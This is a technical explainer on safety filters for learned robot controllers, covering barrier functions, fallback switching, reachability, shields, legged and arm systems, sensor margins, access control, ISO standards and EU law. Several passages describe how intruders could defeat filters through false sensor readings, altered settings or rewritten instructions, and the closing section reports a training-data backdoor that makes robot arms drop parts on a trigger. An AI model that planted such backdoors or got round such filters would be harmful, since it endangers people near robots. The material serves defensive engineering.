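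The robot still travels at about 2.1 metres per second, because this condition limits only its approach to one obstacle. An integrator will also want a speed limit, but clamping the speed after the filter can undo the correction. If a clamp capped sideways movement at 0.3 metres per second, the robot would move at (1.88, −0.3) and approach the obstacle at 1.3 metres per second instead of the permitted 1. Adding the speed limits to the quadratic program as further conditions is safer, because the solver then satisfies all the conditions together.

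Sometimes no action meets every condition, for instance when people approach from both sides. Engineers can let the solver relax a condition about the task, such as staying on course, at a penalty. If safety conditions conflict with each other, engineers have to decide in advance which one the solver may relax or what the robot should do instead.

### When the brakes are weaker than the formula assumes

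The rule v ≤ α(d − 0.5) assumes that the robot reaches each new speed at once. With α at 5 per second, it would permit 3 metres per second until the robot was 1.1 metres from the obstacle, 60 centimetres from the 0.5-metre limit. Braking at 1.6 metres per second squared, the robot needs 2.8 metres to stop from that speed, so it would hit the obstacle even though the filter had calculated a safe speed at every step.

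With α at 1, the filter starts to slow the same robot 3 metres before the line, which is just enough distance for it to stop. A reaction delay of a quarter of a second would add 75 centimetres to the stopping distance, and 3 metres would then be too short. Engineers must therefore match α to the actual robot's brakes and delays to keep it safe. The filter's update interval also matters. If the robot holds each speed for a time Δt, each update multiplies h by 1 − αΔt, so the robot can overshoot the line when αΔt exceeds 1.

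One remedy is to include the braking distance in the barrier function, for example h = d − 0.5 − v²/(2b). Ames and colleagues use a simpler version for a car following another, h = D − τv, where D is the gap and τ is the minimum following time. Standard methods also exist for cases where the action affects the distance only through acceleration. But Wang, Cohen and colleagues point out that the best-known methods assume unlimited force. They applied one to a simulated race car whose acceleration and braking were limited to 1 metre per second squared. The resulting "safe" set included many states from which the car could no longer stay on the track.

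No general method exists for finding a barrier function that respects a machine's limits, and this is usually the hard part for a complicated robot. Other kinds of filter avoid this problem but have drawbacks of their own.

### Switching to a fallback controller

The oldest alternative is to leave the policy alone until the last safe moment and then switch to a simpler controller. In Simplex, an arrangement from the 1990s, a high-performance controller normally runs the machine, and a decision module switches to a backup before the machine leaves the region in which it can recover. The backup does less but is simple enough for engineers to verify. Aerospace engineers call the wider approach run time assurance, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs and Feron, 2021) introduces it.

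For the robot with an obstacle ahead, the fallback could be full braking. The module would switch to it when the remaining distance is barely more than the braking distance plus the distance the robot travels before the next check. This works without anyone understanding the policy's network, and the policy keeps full control in all other situations.

The main weakness of switching to a fallback is that, under a persistent hostile command, the policy accelerates, the fallback brakes, and the policy then regains control and accelerates again. Wang, Cohen and colleagues note that switching interferes least in principle but can produce rapid, erratic changes if the policy keeps driving the robot towards the edge of the safe set. Engineers can reduce this by returning control only once the robot is well inside the safe set again. A barrier filter is less prone to this problem because its correction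 grows gradually.

One way to determine when the module should switch is to simulate whether the fallback would succeed. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three methods that simulate the fallback. Model predictive shielding simulates the policy's next action followed by the fallback, and allows the action only if the simulated robot ends up somewhere safe. Gatekeeper searches for the longest stretch of the policy's plan after which the fallback still works. A backup control barrier function uses the simulation to adjust the policy's action instead of switching to the fallback.

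The fallback can be a manoeuvre other than stopping. The simulated race car is not allowed to go slower than 0.1 metres per second, so Wang, Cohen and colleagues gave it a fallback that slows it almost to that speed while steering away from the edge of the track. The filter simulates this manoeuvre 5 seconds ahead. All these methods are limited by their choice of fallback, however. The filter treats a state as unsafe if the chosen fallback would not save the robot from it, even if a better manoeuvre would.

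### Working backwards from failure

Reachability analysis finds the largest safe set by starting from the failures and working backwards. For example, suppose a robot moves along a row of cells towards a wall, at a speed of up to three cells per step. At each step it can raise its speed by one, lower it by one or keep it the same, and then it moves.

The calculation first marks the states in which the robot will hit the wall at the next step whatever it does. These are speed 2 or 3 with no free cell ahead, and speed 3 with one free cell. It then marks any state in which every option leads to a crash or to a marked state. This adds speed 3 with two free cells, because the robot can slow to 2 but then has no free cells left and cannot slow enough to avoid the wall. Another pass adds no states, so the calculation ends, and the unmarked states form the largest safe set.

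A filter can look up the result instantly. If the robot has three free cells and a speed of 2, accelerating would not cause a crash at this step, but it would leave the robot at speed 3 with no free cells. That is a marked state, so the filter blocks the acceleration and lets the robot keep its speed.

For continuous machines, the calculation gives each state x a value V:

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over a of V(x_next) }

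Here l(x) is the current distance to failure, and x_next is the state that follows action a. V is therefore the closest the robot will come to failure if it acts as well as possible from now on. States with V at zero or above are safe, and the fallback is the action whose next state has the highest V.

The drawback of this method is the size of the table. The race car's state has only five numbers, for position, heading, speed and turning rate, but the grid that Wang, Cohen and colleagues used for it has about 159 million points. They estimate that standard hardware can handle around six numbers in practice. A four-legged robot with 12 joints has at least 36, for the angle and speed of each joint and the position, orientation and motion of the body. At ten grid points per number, the table would need 10³⁶ entries. Engineers therefore either apply the method to a much simpler model of the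 robot or train a neural network to estimate V, which loses the guarantee.

### Planning a way out at every step

A predictive safety filter does its calculation while the robot runs. Before each action, it looks for a plan of N steps that begins as close as possible to what the policy wants and ends somewhere known to be safe:

minimise ‖a₀ − a_policy‖²  subject to  x₁, …, x_N in the constraint set and x_N in a known safe set

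A predictive safety filter carries out only the first action of its plan and then plans again. If it fails to find a new plan, the robot can follow the rest of the previous one, which still ends in the known safe set. That set can be small, because the robot can operate outside it as long as the plan leads there. Replanning also lets the filter account for an obstacle that has just appeared. However, the filter has to solve a much larger problem than a barrier filter in the same time, and it relies on an accurate model of the robot over the whole plan.

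A robot can stay within its constraints without settling. The wheeled robot that swung between +5 and −5 centimetres broke no limit, and a predictive filter whose constraints allowed that movement would let it continue. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds stability guarantees to the filter. The weakest keeps the system within a bounded distance of its target, and the strongest makes it converge on the target. The paper demonstrates the method on a driver-assistance problem, not on a robot with a manipulated controller, but the method addresses the kind of oscillation that amplification causes.

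### Rules that depend on what happened before

Some safety rules depend on the order of events. A filter cannot check the rule "After a protective stop, stay still until an operator presses reset" from the robot's position and speed alone, because the same movement is allowed before the stop and forbidden from then until the reset. Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always hold, what must eventually happen and in what order.

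A program can turn these rules into a shield. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes a shield as a layer that prevents particular actions, crediting 2018 work by Alshiekh and colleagues. The program adds a memory to the robot's state, in this case one bit for "waiting for reset", and then marks hopeless states as in the wall example. The shield blocks any action that breaks a rule or leads to a marked state. It is stronger than a monitor that only checks whether the current action is forbidden, because a robot can obey every rule and still reach a position from which it must break one.

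The drawback is that the program needs a finite list of states. Each additional yes-or-no fact it must remember can double the list, and continuous quantities such as distance must be divided into steps. The shield's proof applies to that simplified model. Shields are therefore better suited to decisions such as whether to enter a room or open a gripper than to controlling individual joints.

### Why walking robots are harder

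For a wheeled robot, almost every method above can use braking to a standstill as its fallback. A walking robot may fall if it stops abruptly, so it needs another skilled movement, and proving when that movement will succeed is much harder.

When a foot lands, the joint speeds change almost instantly, and the equations of motion switch to a new set. A barrier condition limits a rate of change, so it does not by itself cover this jump in speed. According to *SafeMind* (2026), existing barrier methods also mostly leave out the randomness from varied terrain, uncertain footholds and imperfect perception.

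Barrier functions can still work well for a precise task with a good model. Ames and colleagues report a simulation in which the two-legged robot DURUS walked across stepping stones, where missing a stone by a few centimetres would cause a fall. The foot has to be on the stone at the end of the step, when it is too late to correct, so the designers turned this requirement into one that applies throughout the step. They drew two circles such that a foot that stays inside one and outside the other must land on the stone. However, DURUS had a controller built from equations, and the designers could calculate how each torque would affect the foot. A filter that alters a learned policy's joint targets may interrupt a movement that is keeping the robot upright.

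Several teams therefore leave the joints to a learned policy and filter the commands it receives.

### Agile But Safe

The influential paper *Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained two policies for the four-legged Unitree Go1. The first runs to a goal as fast as possible while avoiding obstacles, and it reached 3.1 metres per second on the real robot. The second, for recovery, follows speed commands. It was trained from starting speeds of up to 5.5 metres per second, so it can slow a running robot without making it fall.

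A separate network decides which policy controls the robot. It estimates a reachability value from the robot's velocity, the position of the goal and the distance to obstacles along 11 directions. The estimate predicts whether the policy currently running will reach the goal without a collision, not whether any possible controller could. This made the problem small enough to learn from 200,000 simulated runs. Lower values are better, and the recovery policy takes over when the estimate rises to −0.05 or above. A quick search then finds the speed command that brings the robot closest to its goal while keeping the estimate below that threshold.

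The team compared the running policy with and without this protection in a simulated area of 5.5 by 4 metres with eight obstacles. The figures are averages over three separately trained versions.

| Outcome | Running policy alone | With the recovery system |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 77.3% | 79.1% |
| Collided | 21.7% | 5.7% |
| Ran out of time | 1.0% | 15.2% |
| Average speed in successful runs | 2.39 m/s | 2.08 m/s |

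Collisions fell by 16 percentage points, but successes rose by less than 2. Most of the difference came from runs that timed out while the robot was still searching for a way through. This is a good tradeoff for safety, though an operator would notice the timeouts. On the real robot, the system succeeded in at least 9 of 10 runs at each of three test sites.

Two filters with the same design can differ considerably in how much protection they give, depending on their training signal. Because a collision is sudden, the team relabelled the ten time steps before each one with gradually rising danger values. The protected robot collided in 5.7% of runs with this change and 14.7% without it.

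He and colleagues report that the value network was trained on stationary obstacles, so a fast-moving one can still hit the robot, and that in a dim corridor the robot ran into an object its vision system had missed. The network's dependence on one policy also matters for security, because if an outsider amplified the running policy's actions, the network would still predict the behaviour of the unaltered policy. A hostile goal far outside the training range would be unfamiliar to both the network and the policy.

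### Moving the footsteps

A newer system, *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026), avoids switching policies. Its walking policy for the Unitree Go2 takes a set of foot placements as its command. The filter simulates the next five footsteps with a full physics model and the policy itself. If the simulation predicts no collision, the filter passes the command to the policy. Otherwise, it tries hundreds of altered footstep plans, favours those that avoid obstacles and still serve the task, and sends the policy the first step of the resulting plan.

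The policy runs at 50 actions a second, so the robot keeps its balance while the filter plans only three times a second. In a simulated area scattered with small objects, the filter reduced contact with them to about 30 time steps per run. A barrier filter and a reachability filter, both based on a model that treats the robot as a simple wheeled vehicle, allowed more contacts and changed the planned footsteps more. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older methods because a vehicle model doesn't represent the robot's feet, but it does show how much that simplification hurts performance.

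More computation did not always help, because a better plan that arrives too late can be worse than a rougher one that arrives in time. With one version of the search, increasing the number of rounds from three to six cut the violations in the plan from 9.1 to 6.5 but raised the actual contacts from 28.6 to 45.8. Planning time had grown from 0.26 to 0.64 seconds, and the robot had already moved by the time each plan was ready.

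Most of the remaining contacts happened while a leg was swinging between two safe footholds or when the policy took an extra step of its own. All runs on the real robot succeeded, but the filter ran on an external computer connected by a cable and needed the position and shape of every obstacle in advance. Shirwatkar and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee. Like CMP, their filter does not protect against changes to the policy's output.

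Researchers have also seen safe commands produce unsafe movements in two-legged robots. *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction* (2026) added a filter to a learned walking policy for a simulated Digit humanoid, partly to keep its legs from crossing. Some violations remained because the lower-level controller did not follow the filtered commands exactly. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses a barrier function designed to tolerate such errors. In a simulation with sideways steps and a deliberately inaccurate model, the robot's feet stayed apart with the filter. Without it, they overlapped by more than 3 centimetres, which would be a collision on a real robot.

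### CarryOn: a shield for a robot arm

Arms that work among household objects present another problem because they have to touch some things and avoid others. In *CarryOn*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a shield for arms driven by vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The shield leaves the model's weights unchanged.

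The shield uses a depth camera to locate the surfaces around the arm. A second AI model identifies from the instruction which object the arm should pick up and where it should put it. The shield exempts the object, its destination and the surface under the object, and treats everything else as an obstacle. It then predicts where the gripper and anything it is carrying will go over the next few actions, accounting for the arm's delay in reaching each new target.

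If every predicted position is far enough from the obstacles, the shield releases all the actions. If the fifth position would be too close, it releases the first four actions and checks again. If even the first is too close, the arm moves a short distance up and away from the nearest obstacle. The shield relies on distance thresholds and this simple fallback, not on a barrier function or a calculation of the smallest change that would make an action safe.

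The team tested it on LIBERO-Safety, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm must avoid obstacles on a table or a hand in its workspace. Each figure comes from 900 runs. The table shows the share of runs with at least one violation and, in brackets, the share in which the arm completed the task without a violation. For comparison, the team adapted VLSA, an earlier filter that uses barrier functions.

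| Model | No shield | VLSA | CarryOn |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, original | 71.1% (6.7%) | 49.8% (12.7%) | 22.7% (14.6%) |
| π0.5, further trained on safe examples | 52.6% (25.3%) | 37.7% (25.4%) | 6.1% (25.6%) |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.4% (6.9%) | 42.0% (12.3%) | 17.2% (14.8%) |
| VLAct | 69.3% (4.3%) | 44.8% (13.0%) | 26.1% (13.9%) |

In the second row, training on 19,664 safe demonstrations still left a violation in more than half of the runs. The shield prevented most of these violations but, as with the running robot, mostly turned them into unfinished tasks. The share of tasks completed safely barely changed, while the share of runs that ended with neither a violation nor a success rose from 22% to about 68%.

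With the safety-trained model, at the highest difficulty level of the hand-avoidance tasks, VLSA completed 29.3% of runs without a violation, compared with 16.0% for CarryOn. But VLSA allowed violations in 54.0% of all runs in this setting, and CarryOn in 3.3%. The choice between the two filters therefore depends on how much a collision with a hand matters compared with an unfinished task.

On a real Franka arm, the team placed an obstacle in the path of a model that had learned to move a carrot with nothing in the way. The model completed 0 of 20 runs without contact on its own and all 20 with the shield. The shield clearly helped, but one that worked only 86% of the time would still succeed in all 20 runs about once in 20 such tests. The test also covered only one kind of task.

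The geometric check took 21 milliseconds on average, but processing the camera images took 171. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels more than 8 centimetres during the image processing, so the distance thresholds have to allow for movement that the shield has not yet detected.

All of these tests involved a model's ordinary mistakes, not hostile commands. The instruction is a weak point because it determines which objects the arm may touch. An attacker who could rewrite it might be able to move an object, or even a person's hand, from the list of obstacles to the list of exemptions, and the shield would then allow the arm to touch it.

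## What must hold for a safety filter to keep its promise?

A safety filter's guarantee holds only under certain conditions. In the example with one obstacle, the filter limits the robot's speed to α(d − 0.5). This keeps the robot at least half a metre from the obstacle only if the distance d is accurate and recent, the robot moves as the model predicts, and the filter can find a permitted action. The motors must also receive only that action, and nobody must have altered the filter. An intruder who cannot get an unsafe action past the filter may be able to break one of these conditions instead.

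### Accurate state

Suppose a sensor overstates every distance by 0.3 metres. If the filter stops the robot when the reading falls to 0.5 metres, the robot is actually 0.2 metres from the obstacle. The filter's log shows no violation because it contains the same wrong distances. If the error were 0.5 metres or more, the robot would hit the obstacle.

The remedy is a margin m for the sensor's error:

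v ≤ α (d_measured − 0.5 − m)

If a reading is never more than m too long, then d_measured − m never exceeds the true distance, and the robot obeys the original rule. With m at 0.3 metres, the robot in the example stops at 0.5 metres again. The drawback is lost space, since a robot with an exact sensor now stops at 0.8 metres, and one whose readings are 0.3 metres too short stops at 1.1 metres.

Falsified measurements can mislead a filter in the same way, and the error may exceed the margin an engineer chose for ordinary sensor noise.

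### GUARDIAN: calculating the margin while the robot runs

A fixed margin is hard to choose when a neural network estimates the robot's state from a camera image, because a small change in the image can cause a large change in the estimate. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) calculates a new bound on the estimate's error at every step.

The calculation starts from an assumption about the largest change, ε, that anyone could have made to any one number in the image. The true image must then lie within ε of the received one. A verification program called CROWN calculates a lower and an upper limit on the network's output that hold for every image in that range, not only for a sample of them. GUARDIAN widens the result by e, the largest error the network makes on unaltered images:

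X = [lower limit − e, upper limit + e]

If ε and e are right, the true state is somewhere in X. In the obstacle example, the network might report 1.2 metres while distances in X range from 0.9 to 1.5 metres. With α at 1 per second, a filter that treated the reported distance as exact would permit 0.7 metres per second, and one that used the shortest distance in X would permit 0.4.

GUARDIAN itself uses the value V from reachability analysis, which is zero or above in every state from which the machine can stay safe. For a proposed action a, it finds the lowest value that could follow:

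Φ(X, a) = min over s in X and w in W of V(f(s, a, w))

Here f predicts the next state, and W contains the disturbances the designer allows for, such as gusts of wind. If Φ is zero or above, the filter passes the action. Otherwise it sends the action that makes Φ as high as possible.

Rober and colleagues tested this on a simulated aircraft that taxied at 5 metres per second and had to stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. A network estimated its position from images of 8 by 16 pixels. When an attack altered the images, the aircraft stayed on the runway with the GUARDIAN filter but left it without the filter. Each step took 0.032 seconds on a desktop processor from 2015, within the control interval of 0.1 seconds.

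The team also simulated 100,000 paths consistent with the altered images, and the aircraft stayed safe on all of them. For about 3 metres of the route, X extended outside the safe set, so the filter could not confirm that the aircraft was safe and steered as hard as possible away from the edge. This was the right response for every position in X.

The proof assumes such a response is available. If X is so wide that a robot in a corridor might be close to either wall, steering away from one could take it into the other. The guarantee also no longer holds if an attacker changes the image by more than ε.

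In another simulation, a vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks, with errors of up to 0.05 in each measurement. A standard reachability filter let the vehicle leave its permitted 10-by-10-metre area, while GUARDIAN kept it inside in every run shown. GUARDIAN could restrict the vehicle less when the landmarks formed a square, because false measurements then caused smaller errors than with a triangular layout, where most of the landmarks lay near one diagonal. An integrator may therefore recover some of the lost space by placing sensors or landmarks better.

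All of these results come from simulation, and the proof covers only machines with a single control input. The vehicle had two inputs, but its motion separates into two independent directions. GUARDIAN also relies on a reachability table, which becomes far too large for a walking robot. Rober and colleagues plan to try learned approximations of the table.

### Recent data

An old reading can be as harmful as a wrong one. If a robot drives at 1 metre per second towards a person who is walking towards it at 1.2 metres per second, the gap closes at 2.2 metres per second, and a reading that is 0.2 seconds old overstates the gap by 44 centimetres. If a sensor program freezes at a reading of 3 metres, a filter with α at 1 will keep permitting speeds of up to 2.5 metres per second until the robot hits something.

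A filter can subtract the greatest distance by which the gap may have shrunk since the measurement:

v ≤ α (d_measured − 0.5 − m − cA)

Here A is the reading's age and c is the highest possible closing speed, which for a stationary obstacle is the robot's own top speed. With a reading of 1.5 metres, a margin of 0.3 metres, a top speed of 1 metre per second and an age of 0.2 seconds, the permitted speed is 0.5 metres per second. Without the two corrections, it would be 1 metre per second. The age must be counted from the moment of measurement, because a message that spent half a second in a queue is at least half a second old when it arrives.

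The filter also needs a maximum age for each reading. If a reading is older than that, the filter treats it as missing and moves the robot to a safe state. Engineers call this failing closed. The safe state is usually a standstill for a wheeled robot and a controlled stop for a walking one.

Moulard and colleagues recommend designing commands to tolerate a lost connection, for example by sending a destination instead of a velocity. If the connection drops, a robot that has received a destination stops when it gets there, while one that has received only a velocity keeps moving until a watchdog stops it.

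### A model that matches the robot

A filter that assumes a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared reserves 45 centimetres for braking from 1.2 metres per second. If a load increases the robot's mass by half and the brakes exert the same force, the robot needs 68 centimetres. Worn tyres, a wet floor or a replacement motor can also lengthen the stopping distance.

Engineers can design a filter for the worst case within a range of masses and braking forces, but a wide range makes the robot overcautious all the time. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues propose updating the filter whenever the design data change (*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, 2026).

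Their shield has three kinds of parameter: the available actions, the equations of motion and the safe set. Other engineering models of the same robot, such as its mechanical design, also imply values for these parameters. A program compares the values, and if they differ, it marks the shield as invalid and copies the new values into it. The learned policy has no readable parameter for mass or braking force, so the program evaluates it by results, such as how often it reaches its goal. If the results fall below a threshold, engineers retrain the policy.

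The team tested the idea on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal among ten round obstacles. For each obstacle, the shield kept this quantity at zero or above:

h = distance to the obstacle's edge − M v² / (2F)

The team trained five policies with the vehicle's mass M set to 1 and its greatest braking force F set to 2, in the simulation's own units. When the vehicle moves towards the obstacle at a speed v of 2, the shield reserves a braking distance of 1. If the greatest braking force falls to 0.5, the vehicle needs a distance of 4 to stop, but a shield still set to the old force reserves only 1.

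The team changed the mass, the braking force and the accelerating force in steps, and ran each policy 100 times at each setting. With an outdated shield, the vehicle collided with obstacles mainly when its brakes were weak or its mass was high. With an updated shield, it had no collisions at any setting, but weak brakes led to more interventions because the shield reserved more room. Retraining the policy helped when the accelerating force was high but otherwise made little difference, perhaps because the task was simple.

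Frequent interventions did not reliably indicate a bad policy. When the vehicle was lighter or could accelerate harder, the shield intervened more often, but the vehicle still reached its goal about as often or more often. An assessor who counts interventions should therefore also measure whether the robot completes its task.

The experiment left out a difficult step, measuring the robot's new mass and braking force, because the program read both directly from the simulator. A real robot's brakes wear without any change to the design file, so someone has to measure the stopping distance at intervals or estimate it during operation. Automatic updating also gives an intruder another target, because anyone who can enter a falsely high braking force in the design data can weaken the shield without changing its code.

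### A permitted action at every moment

A filter is guaranteed to find a permitted action if the robot can always remain in its safe set. Stolz and colleagues require that the robot can do so under every disturbance within the assumed bounds. If a designer chooses a safe set without checking this condition, the solver may find no permitted action.

Larger margins make this more likely. Suppose a robot on a straight line has obstacles 0.7 metres ahead and 0.7 metres behind, and α is 1 per second. Without a margin for sensor error, the filter permits speeds from −0.2 to 0.2 metres per second. With a margin of 0.3 metres, the filter requires the robot to reverse at 0.1 metres per second or more to avoid the obstacle ahead, and to drive forward at 0.1 or more to avoid the one behind. No speed meets both conditions. The margin raises the smallest gap in which the filter can work from 1 metre to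 1.6.

Rober and colleagues saw a failure of this kind when they compared GUARDIAN with three barrier filters that allow for uncertain measurements. The simulated system had to stay between −1 and 1. With measurement errors of up to 0.1, an adaptive filter let the system leave that range, while a robust filter and a measurement-robust filter kept it inside but restricted it more than GUARDIAN did. When the largest error rose to 0.2, the measurement-robust filter's optimisation failed and the robust and adaptive filters let the system leave the range, while GUARDIAN kept it inside. The three barrier filters were not designed to defend against attacks, so the comparison shows their limits, not a flaw in their proofs.

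A solver can also run out of time or return an approximate answer. Stolz and colleagues' equations were too complex for fast solvers to solve exactly, so the team used a linear approximation and tightened each condition to cover the error.

When the solver fails, a program that ignores the error code might send the policy's original action or repeat the last approved one, which was safe for a different position. A filter that fails closed sends a fallback action instead. For the robot between two obstacles, the fallback can be to stop, because the robot would still have 0.4 metres of space on each side even if both readings were 0.3 metres too long.

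### Control of every route to the motors

A filter limits only the commands that pass through it. Besides the main action topic, commands may reach the motors through a maintenance tool, the manufacturer's app or a direct connection to the motor electronics. An integrator has to list these routes and close each one or put it behind the filter.

ROS 2's access controls for topics are based on two principles described in its design document on access policies. The first is "deny by default", under which a program can use a resource only if a rule explicitly allows it. The second is least privilege, under which each program gets only the access its job requires. The table applies both principles to a robot with a learned policy.

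| Program | May publish to | What an intruder who controls it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick or planner | Command topic | Send hostile commands, whose resulting actions the filter still checks |
| Sensor programs | Their own sensor topics | Give false readings to the policy and perhaps to the filter |
| Policy | Proposed-action topic | Propose hostile actions, which the filter still checks |
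| Safety filter | Approved-action topic | Send any action to the motors |

The motor driver reads only the approved-action topic, so an intruder who takes over the planner cannot send actions straight to the motors. However, this makes the filter the most valuable target on the robot.

ROS 2's *Setting access controls* explains how to write these rules in a permissions file, which can deny everything it does not list. The integrator signs the file with a private key, which should not be on the robot because anyone who obtains it can authorise different rules. Every ROS 2 program also needs permission to use the channels that manage parameters, so the integrator has to restrict which programs can write to the filter's parameter channels. Otherwise, another program could change the filter's limits without publishing an action.

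A permissions file has no effect while security is off. According to ROS 2's *Setting up security*, the integrator turns security on with one setting and selects strict enforcement with another. In the more permissive mode, a program without valid credentials can still start, but it runs without protection. An assessor should therefore read the file and check the mode on the running robot.

*AffectGuard-HRI*, a hobby project by a developer who uses the name oleg-vdv, combines access control with fixed limits in a home robot that adjusts its behaviour to a person's apparent emotions. The programs that analyse the person's face and voice have no permission to publish to the motion topics, and a clamp keeps every movement command within fixed limits. In simulation, the robot slowed from 0.15 to 0.045 metres per second when the person seemed angry. The developer has not yet tested the full security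 exchange on real hardware.

The robot still needs the clamp, because the analysis programs' output helps determine its speed.

### Protection and independence of the filter

An intruder who can change the filter's code, limits or model can defeat it without falsifying its inputs. Moulard and colleagues recommend digitally signing programs, giving as few users and programs as possible write access to settings, and logging every change. They also suggest a fault monitor that can restore safe settings if a bad configuration makes the robot unavailable. The log should be stored where the intruder cannot erase it.

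How much these measures help depends on what the filter shares with the rest of the robot. If the filter runs as a separate program under its own user account, a crash in the policy does not stop the filter, and the policy's account cannot edit the filter's files. But an intruder who gains full administrative control of the computer, as the flaws in the Unitree G1 allowed, can change both programs.

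Running the filter on a separate computer between the policy and the motors gives more protection. That computer can accept proposed actions in one fixed format and allow no remote login, which leaves an intruder few ways in. Every connection from the policy's computer to the motors has to run through it, since a second cable would bypass the filter.

Separate sensors matter because a false reading from a shared sensor can mislead both the policy and the filter. Suppose a filter misses 1 in 100 dangerous actions, for reasons unrelated to the policy's mistakes. Out of 1,000 dangerous actions, it would miss about 10. If 100 of the 1,000 result from a false distance reading that the filter also uses, it would miss those 100 and about 9 of the rest. The filter would then miss about eleven times as many dangerous actions, even though its software is as reliable as before. An intruder can make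 this worse by attacking whatever the policy and the filter share.

A filter with its own distance sensor can use the shorter of the two readings. This protects the robot if either sensor overestimates the distance, as long as the other one is right. But a fault in either sensor can then stop the robot unnecessarily.

The connection between the filter and the motors should fail closed too. If the robot stops only when it receives a stop message, a broken cable removes the protection. A safer design lets the motors run only while the filter keeps renewing an enable signal, so the robot goes to its safe state if the filter crashes or loses contact. But anyone who can interrupt the connection can then trigger a stop, so the connection needs the same protection as the stop channel.

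### What the ISO standards require

ISO 13849-1, last revised in 2023, applies to the parts of a machine's control system that carry out safety functions, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit. It grades each function from performance level a, the lowest, to e. Level d requires an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years) of continuous operation.

The standard also sorts hardware designs into categories. In category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function, and the system must detect single faults where this is reasonably practicable. Designers usually meet this requirement with two channels that can each stop the machine. A filter that runs on the same general-purpose computer as the policy would be unlikely to qualify, because one fault in that computer could disable the filter. Manufacturers can instead put simple limits on speed, force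 and position in a certified safety controller, and run a more sophisticated filter on the main computer as an additional layer.

The failure rate accounts for faults but not for intrusions. A filter that fails by chance once in 114 years may fail on the first day if an intruder can access its settings.

Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and part 2 covers their installation in a working system. The 2011 edition generally required performance level d with a category 3 structure. The 2025 edition gives more detailed requirements for individual safety functions, takes the class of robot into account, and adds cybersecurity where it affects safety. A maker of home humanoids can use the standard's methods but, because it is written for industrial robots, cannot rely on it to cover every hazard, such as a fall.

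### What EU law requires from January 2027

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) makes protection against tampering a legal safety requirement. In the table, the left column summarises parts of the regulation's Annex III, and the right column, which is not part of the law, applies them to a robot with a safety filter.

| Requirement | Application to a filtered robot |
|---|---|
| Connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazard (1.1.9) | Commands from an app or cloud service must not make the robot dangerous |
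| The manufacturer must identify and adequately protect software and data that are critical to compliance (1.1.9) | This includes the filter's code, limits and model of the robot |
| The machine must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, legitimate or not (1.1.9) | Raising a speed limit must leave a record |
| Safety limits come from the manufacturer's risk assessment, and nobody may change settings in a way that could create a hazard (1.2.1) | Other programs must not be able to raise the limits during operation |
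| Protective devices must stay fully effective or give a stop command (1.2.1) | A filter that loses its inputs must fail closed |
| Interruption or return of power or the network must not lead to a hazard (1.2.6) | The robot must not resume an old command when it reconnects |

Section 1.2.1 also requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". Publicly disclosed flaws in similar robots would make it hard for a manufacturer to argue that an attack on an open command topic was unforeseeable. The manufacturer must also enable a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years after each upload.

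Under the rules on emergency stops, a stop must act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and it may trigger protective movements where necessary. A humanoid that cannot simply cut its power could therefore lower itself to the ground before its motors switch off.

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, as EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, confirms in its notice *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. It will also apply in Northern Ireland, as noted in a Northern Ireland Assembly document. It replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive with no transition period, according to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a law firm's analysis.

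CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), published by a European association of machine tool makers, asks the European Commission to postpone the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity provisions to 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full. It argues that the detailed standards would arrive too late for manufacturers to use. *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, published by IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, reports that the industry groups put the cost at more than €1 million for each platform design. It also reports that the European Trade Union Confederation opposes a delay, partly because the hazards of remote access have been known for years.

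The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI amended the regulation in July 2026 but left sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 unchanged, so manufacturers should plan for January 2027. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, such as AI that serves as a safety component, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

A learned safety filter may need outside approval sooner. According to Gowling WLG's analysis, any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions will need certification by a notified body, an organisation that EU countries authorise to assess products. The regulation's wording is narrower, referring to "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. A network whose weights never change after delivery may or may not fit that description, and the industry groups have complained that the meaning is unclear. The question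 doesn't arise for a filter based only on equations, but the maker of a filter like the one in *Agile But Safe*, where a network decides when to switch policies, should settle it with a notified body early.

### Harm within the motion limits

Even if all these conditions hold, a filter enforces only the rules it was given. Most of those rules concern speed, force, position and distance, and a robot can obey them while doing the wrong thing.

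Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, demonstrated this on two commercial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, planted through a network's training data, that appears only in particular circumstances. The arms sorted or packed parts correctly in 8 to 10 of 10 ordinary runs, depending on the arm and the task. When the backdoor was activated, they performed the planted behaviour, such as dropping a part, in 8 to 10 of 10 runs. The movements stayed within what the arms could physically carry out and their controllers would accept.

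The team did not test a barrier or reachability filter, but such a filter is not designed to block a movement that stays inside its safe set. A rule that the gripper may open only when the part is resting on a surface would prevent the drop, but the arm could still put the part in the wrong container, so an integrator needs a separate check on the result of the task.

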